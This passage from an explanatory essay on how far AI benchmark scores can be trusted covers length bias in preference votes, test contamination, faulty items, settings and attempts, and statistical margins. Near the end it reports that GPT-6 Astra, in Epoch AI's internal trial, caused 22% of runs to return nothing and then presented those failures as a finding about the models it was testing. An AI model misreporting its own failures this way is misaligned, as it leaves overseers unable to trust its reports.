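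When voters prefer longer answers, developers have a reason to lengthen them whether or not the extra text helps anyone. The agent in RSI Arena that treated length as the only way to improve its results did so on the basis of a few hundred comparisons. A company with access to millions of votes could learn much subtler preferences.

### The case that fuller answers are better

The same data can support the opposite view, that longer answers win votes because they are more complete. Someone who asks how to treat a burn or compare two mortgages usually needs more than one sentence, and an answer that covers the likely follow-up questions saves time. The regressions don't measure completeness, and neither do the accuracy scores used by Fradkin and colleagues, because a short answer can be accurate and still leave out half of what the user needed.

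Completeness would also explain why length matters most among short answers. Going from 60 tokens to 200 often adds something essential, while going from 1,500 to 1,640 rarely does. If people instead took length as a sign of expertise, the effect would have less reason to fade as answers get longer. The evidence from Compar:IA is only suggestive, though, because the way it measures length could produce much of the same pattern.

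Voters in conversations with several turns have seen more of each model's work, so they should rely less on first impressions. In Compar:IA, the effect of bold text fell from 15.8% in conversations with one turn to 3.1% in longer ones. The effect of length fell only from 10.9% to 7.7%, a change that could be due to chance. Bold text may therefore influence votes partly through first impressions, while length seems to matter for some other reason. But users decide whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

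Voters notice serious mistakes. In the study by Fradkin and colleagues, accuracy had the largest effect on votes, mostly at the low end of the scale. An answer with a score of 7 beat an otherwise identical one with a score of 3 73% of the time. The preference for length also depended on the prompt, rising from 60% to 66% for some kinds of request, as expected if people want more detail for some questions than for others. About 9% of users preferred shorter answers.

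Votes are also fairly consistent over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that the stronger of two unchanged models kept about the same share of decisive votes from January to mid-August 2024, even as voters rejected both answers more often. This lasting lead rules out random clicking as the explanation, but not a stable preference for long answers.

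The comparison with capability benchmarks gives this view some support, since removing the effect of style did not make the French ranking a better predictor of ability. But the developers of the most capable models may also put the most work into style. Style would then predict ability across models even if it did not improve any individual answer.

Longer answers probably win votes partly because they look impressive and partly because they are better. Going from 61 tokens to 508 is unlikely to have won votes on appearance alone, though some of the extra paragraphs in a 1,500-token answer probably don't help the reader. The votes collected so far can't separate the two effects, because the longer answers nearly always differed in content as well.

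### Varying length with the content held fixed

An experiment could settle much of this. The evaluator would take a model's answer, write a longer version that makes the same claims, and show both to voters in random order. If voters choose the longer version half the time, length alone doesn't affect their choice. If they choose it 56% of the time, as Chatbot Arena's coefficient implies for a one-standard-deviation difference in length, they are rewarding length itself. About 540 decisive votes would give an 80% chance of detecting a preference of that size, and RSI Arena collected about 1,000 in four days.

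A program can remove headings and bold text from an answer without changing a word, so the effect of formatting on votes is easy to test. Zilinskas and colleagues propose such a test. They predict that if formatting helps voters find their way around an answer, it will matter more in single-turn conversations than in longer ones.

Length is more difficult, because extra words nearly always add something. The padded lists that Zheng and colleagues used to test judge models only repeated points, and few chatbots write like that. A useful experiment would need several versions of each answer. One could repeat points in other words, another could explain the same facts more fully, and a third could add new facts that an expert had checked. A version with false but plausible additions would show whether voters reward detail they can't verify. The evaluator could also measure the value of content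 separately by adding facts and cutting other words to keep the length the same.

An experiment that isolated the effect of length would show how many points rankings should deduct for it. With Chatbot Arena's 2024 length coefficient of 0.249, style control takes about 43 points off the lead of a model whose answers are one standard deviation longer than its rival's. If the experiment found that length alone accounted for only 0.10, the correct deduction would be about 17 points, and style control would be deducting about 26 too many.

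## How to read a reported score

Most readers have only the announced score and whatever the developer and the benchmark's creators have published about it. They can't search the model's training data or run experiments on voters. A few checks, in roughly this order, help them judge how much the score means.

1. Find out when the items became public and when the model's training data ends. Items written after that date can't have leaked into training. The benchmark's release date is not enough, because 38.2% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reuse material from older benchmarks or human exams. The end date should also cover post-training, where a few copies of a test can make up a large share of the data.
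2. Look up how the developer filtered the training data. A filter that looks for shared wording can catch exact copies but misses most rewordings and translations. A low contamination rate means little unless the developer gives the matching rule and the share of test items that matched.
3. Check whether a related benchmark rose too. If a new model gains ten points on one mathematics benchmark and nothing on another, a leak or practice on that kind of question may explain the gain. The second benchmark must be neither so hard that the model is guessing nor so easy that it has no room to improve.
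4. Look for an audit of the test items. Faulty items lower the scores of models that work only from the question, and they favour a model that remembers the expected answer.
5. Note the tools, the number of attempts, the reasoning effort and any cost limit. Two scores are comparable only if these match.
6. For a preference ranking, read the raw rank, the style-adjusted rank and the typical answer length together. If a model with long answers falls many places after the adjustment, its raw rank depends heavily on style, though some of the extra text may be useful. If the two ranks are close, it matters little which one the reader trusts.

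### Faulty test items

Faulty items are common well beyond the two coding benchmarks that OpenAI abandoned. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent compared each task's instructions with its software environment and with its tests or reference answer. It reported major flaws, which make a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of tasks. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics and 14.1% in coding, but 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in safety.

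The agent makes mistakes too. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had independently proposed fixes for 21 faults. A version of the audit that could also read records of models' attempts found 14 of them, and those 14 made up 58% of its findings on the same tasks. Some of the other findings may be real faults that the maintainers overlooked. If 60% of the tasks flagged in the large audit are truly broken, and the agent missed a third of all broken tasks, the real share of broken tasks is about 23%. This rough estimate is close to the reported figure.

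When Wang and colleagues removed the flagged tasks, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Part of the rise could come from the agent wrongly flagging hard tasks as broken, since removing hard tasks also raises scores.

Difficult benchmarks are hard to check, even for specialists. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, some at research level. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The finished audit corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, according to Digital Applied (2026), so 42% had been faulty. Scores rose across the board on the corrected version, which suggests that many models had been losing points for right answers.

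Results for individual questions can help auditors decide which ones to check. Stanford AI Lab describes a method that flags questions with unusual patterns of right and wrong answers across models. For example, a question that strong models miss and weak ones get right may have the wrong reference answer. Experts then review the flagged questions, and they found up to 84% of them to be flawed.

### Tools, attempts and settings

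In early September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released models within days of one another and reported DeepSWE scores ranging from 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Marie (2026) points out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that these scores did not come from one controlled experiment. Each developer tested its own new model and took at least some of its competitors' scores from public rankings or other companies' announcements. A developer may also spend weeks finding the best settings for its own model, then compare the result with a rival's older score at lower effort.

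The same model can therefore have very different scores in different tables. Marie gives these examples from two benchmarks for AI agents:

| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Google's table also gave 75.4% for Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, but Google had copied the number from Anthropic. A matching score isn't independent confirmation if it was copied from the original report.

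Even on simple question-and-answer tests, scores depend on the settings. The Decoder reports that one model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond, depending on the configuration. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the software that controls the agent could shift the score by up to 11 points.

Extra attempts can raise a score much more. If a model has a chance p of solving an item on each try, the chance that at least one of k independent tries succeeds is

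1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 10% chance of answering each item correctly would score 10% with one try and 57% with eight. The higher figure is useful to someone who can check answers automatically, as programmers often can, but not to someone who needs the first answer to be right. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* gives an example from early 2025, when OpenAI's o3-mini scored 20% on FrontierMath with eight tries and 32% with a tool for running Python code.

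Developers' reported scores can be close to independent results. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on eight models from 2023 to 2025 and compared the results with published scores, nearly all from the developers. The published scores ranged from 2.7 points lower to 2.8 points higher than Epoch AI's and were 0.7 points higher on average. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the test could miss gaps smaller than about four to six points in a single model. The comparison can't reveal leaks, because Epoch AI used the same questions as the published tests.

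### A lead of four points on 500 items

Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 76% on the same 500 items. The standard error of A's score is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 3.5 points either way. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

SE = √(s_A(1 − s_A)/n + s_B(1 − s_B)/n),

where s_A and s_B are the scores and n is the number of items. This comes to 2.6 points, so the margin on the difference is about 5 points. The true gap could be anything from a one-point lead for B to a nine-point lead for A.

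But the scores are not independent, because both models answered the same items. If the benchmark happens to contain many easy items, both scores go up and the gap between them hardly changes. An item-by-item comparison removes this shared luck. It uses a table like this one, with invented numbers that match the two scores:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 360 | 40 |
| A wrong | 20 | 80 |

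Only the 60 items on which the models disagree separate them. If A alone solves a items and B alone solves b, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n.

If A alone answers 40 items correctly on a 500-item test and B alone answers 20, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 points and the margin of error is 3 points, so A's four-point lead is statistically significant. If the two models' successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 172 items and the margin would be 5 points, as the simple formula gives. Models usually fail many of the same items, so the true margin is normally narrower. Readers can calculate the true margin only if someone publishes each model's result on every item.

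Readers will often have to calculate even the simple margin of error themselves, because only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These margins also assume that the items are a random sample of the problems the benchmark is meant to represent, but 27.0% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever material was easy to obtain. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so practice may have improved since.

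Margins of this kind don't account for leaks. Suppose A's true score is also 76%, but a sixth of the items (83 of them) leaked and A solves them all. It would have solved about 63 of those anyway, so the leak adds 20 correct answers, or four points, which is A's entire lead. The formula f·(p_m − p_g) gives the same result. If A solved only 88% of the leaked items, a third of the benchmark would have to leak to produce the same lead.

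Comparing models item by item does not solve this problem, and neither does using a larger benchmark. Both narrow the margin of error, which may even make the false lead look more certain.

Checking the items' dates may not show whether test questions leaked. If 100 of the 500 items were newer than A's training data, A would score about 76% on those and 81% on the other 400. The margin of error on that five-point difference is about nine points, so a reader could easily miss the leak. The newer items might also be harder, which would produce the same pattern without a leak.

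### Private and refreshed tests

Benchmark creators can try to prevent leaks by keeping test questions secret. Bean and colleagues advise them to hold some back, and Al-Lawati and colleagues discuss having a trusted third party run private tests. Secret questions stay off the web, but testing a commercial model through its online service still sends them to its developer. The main drawback is that outsiders can't check the test. For example, most mathematicians couldn't notice the errors in FrontierMath's problems because the problems were unpublished.

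*When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, seems to weaken the case for private tests. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks for saturation, the point at which a benchmark can no longer reliably separate the best models. They classed 29 as saturated and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. They conclude that secrecy alone does not keep a benchmark useful.

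Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the evidence on private tests is weak. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the saturation rate among private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%. A private test can also saturate without any inflated scores, if models become good enough to answer its questions. The finding is therefore no reason to doubt that private items protect against leaks.

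The count of 29 also depends on how the researchers measured saturation. Their index is

S = exp(−(Δ/SE)²),

where Δ is the gap between the first and fifth models and SE is its standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they calculate SE as if a test with n items had only √n. If A and B from the example were first and fifth, the index would be 0.90, which counts as very high saturation. With the real number of items it would be 0.10, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change for all 60 benchmarks, only 18.3% stayed in the same category, though the order of the benchmarks remained similar.

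Another option is to replace the test questions regularly, so that copies have less time to spread. Al-Lawati and colleagues note that this takes a lot of work and makes scores from different years hard to compare. Evaluators can restore the comparison by running older models on the new questions, but only while those models are still available. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* records that Epoch AI did this for a selection of models after correcting FrontierMath.

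New test questions may also become more expensive to write. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that a question separates the best models only if it is near the limit of their ability, and that fewer experts can write such questions as models improve. Its economic model assumes this rising cost rather than proving it, and its evidence on experts' pay comes from micro1, a company that supplies expert labour. But the point about difficulty is sound, since new questions that every leading model answers correctly can't rank those models.

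Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing the questions in a form that models can answer but not learn from. A language model converts a question into long lists of numbers before it answers. The benchmark's creators would withhold the text and publish enough of these numbers for the model to produce an answer. Only the model that produced the numbers can use them directly, so evaluators would have to translate them for every other model without changing that model's score. They would also have to show that reconstructing the text is impractical.

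### Publishing the audit

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for anyone who reports a score. The trail would record how people reviewed the items and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the creators did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the report would also include a score on that part.

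The second score is the most useful of these. In the example, A and B would both score 76% on the 417 items that had not leaked, and A's lead would disappear. An audit of the test alone can't identify those items, though, so the developer would also have to search its training data and publish the matches.

Current disclosures fall well short of this. In a footnote to the Claude Opus 4.7 release, Anthropic says its memorization checks flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a benchmark called Expert-SWE (Internal), up from 68.5% for the previous model, but Ganhotra notes that the announcement doesn't describe the benchmark's contents or how OpenAI checked them. Readers can't run any of the checks on a score like that.

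Publishing a detailed audit can reveal test items that are meant to stay secret. *The Benchmark Ceiling* therefore recommends protecting the items but publishing the procedures for writing, checking and retiring them. Benchmarks that are already public don't have this problem. Wang and colleagues released all their findings task by task, so anyone can examine a disputed item or recalculate a score without the flagged ones.

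Outside reviewers can fill some of the gap, but they need information too. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* announced the results of Epoch AI's reviews of eight benchmarks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). One passed, three were flawed, and the other four had too little published information for a verdict.

### Rankings and levels

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who co-wrote the earlier study of training on the test task, has written a book about benchmarks. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He thinks they are broken but fixable, and argues that their rankings deserve more trust than their absolute scores.

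Good evidence supports this view. In the ImageNet study described earlier, models did worse on new images but kept their order. When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar. The table of agent benchmarks above fits the same pattern. On AutomationBench, Meta's scores for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are about twice as high as Anthropic's, but Opus 5 ranks higher in both sets of results.

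A ranking stays the same when an error affects all models about equally, as harder images, wrong reference answers and a different agent program often do. Leaks and practice on a particular test may affect models unequally, because developers use different training data. For example, the newer models in Hardt's own study owed their lead over older ones to such practice. Rankings can also change easily when scores are close. Removing the flagged tasks changed the order of some models in the study by Wang and colleagues, and the order of A and B could change if only 20 answers changed.

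Even an accurate ranking covers only what the benchmark measures. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall Epoch Capabilities Index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A programmer who chose by the overall ranking would pick the model with the lower software engineering score.

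Some decisions depend on how well a model performs, not just how it ranks. A hospital deciding whether a model is safe enough to summarize patient records learns little from the fact that the model ranks first.

### Testing models on one's own work

Someone with a particular use in mind can avoid many of these problems by testing models on their own tasks. A company, for example, can use its recent internal work, which is unlikely to be in any training data if the company has kept it private. This also tests models on real work, while fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed use complete real-world tasks.

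In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing a chart or planning a research project. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to human colleagues. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both met 65% of the requirements on average.

Models that score 65% may have met the easier requirements without being able to do 65% of the work. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues had removed the task of making a basic chart from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first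 try.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a further comparison of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None of the six met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Leading the index therefore did not guarantee that a model could do Epoch AI's work.

The equal averages in October don't show that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are equally good at this work. If the gap between them had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the 95% margin of error on the average gap over 11 tasks would be about 13 points. The tasks are also specific to a research group, so a law firm or a hospital might find a clear difference.

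A private test is most useful when it closely matches the intended use. Each model should have the tools and time it would have in practice, and the graders shouldn't know which model produced which result. Even a test with 50 tasks can detect only large differences. If two models get different results on 15 of them, one has to win at least 12 of those 15 for its lead to be statistically significant. With an 11 to 4 split, the buyer would do better to add tasks or choose the cheaper model.
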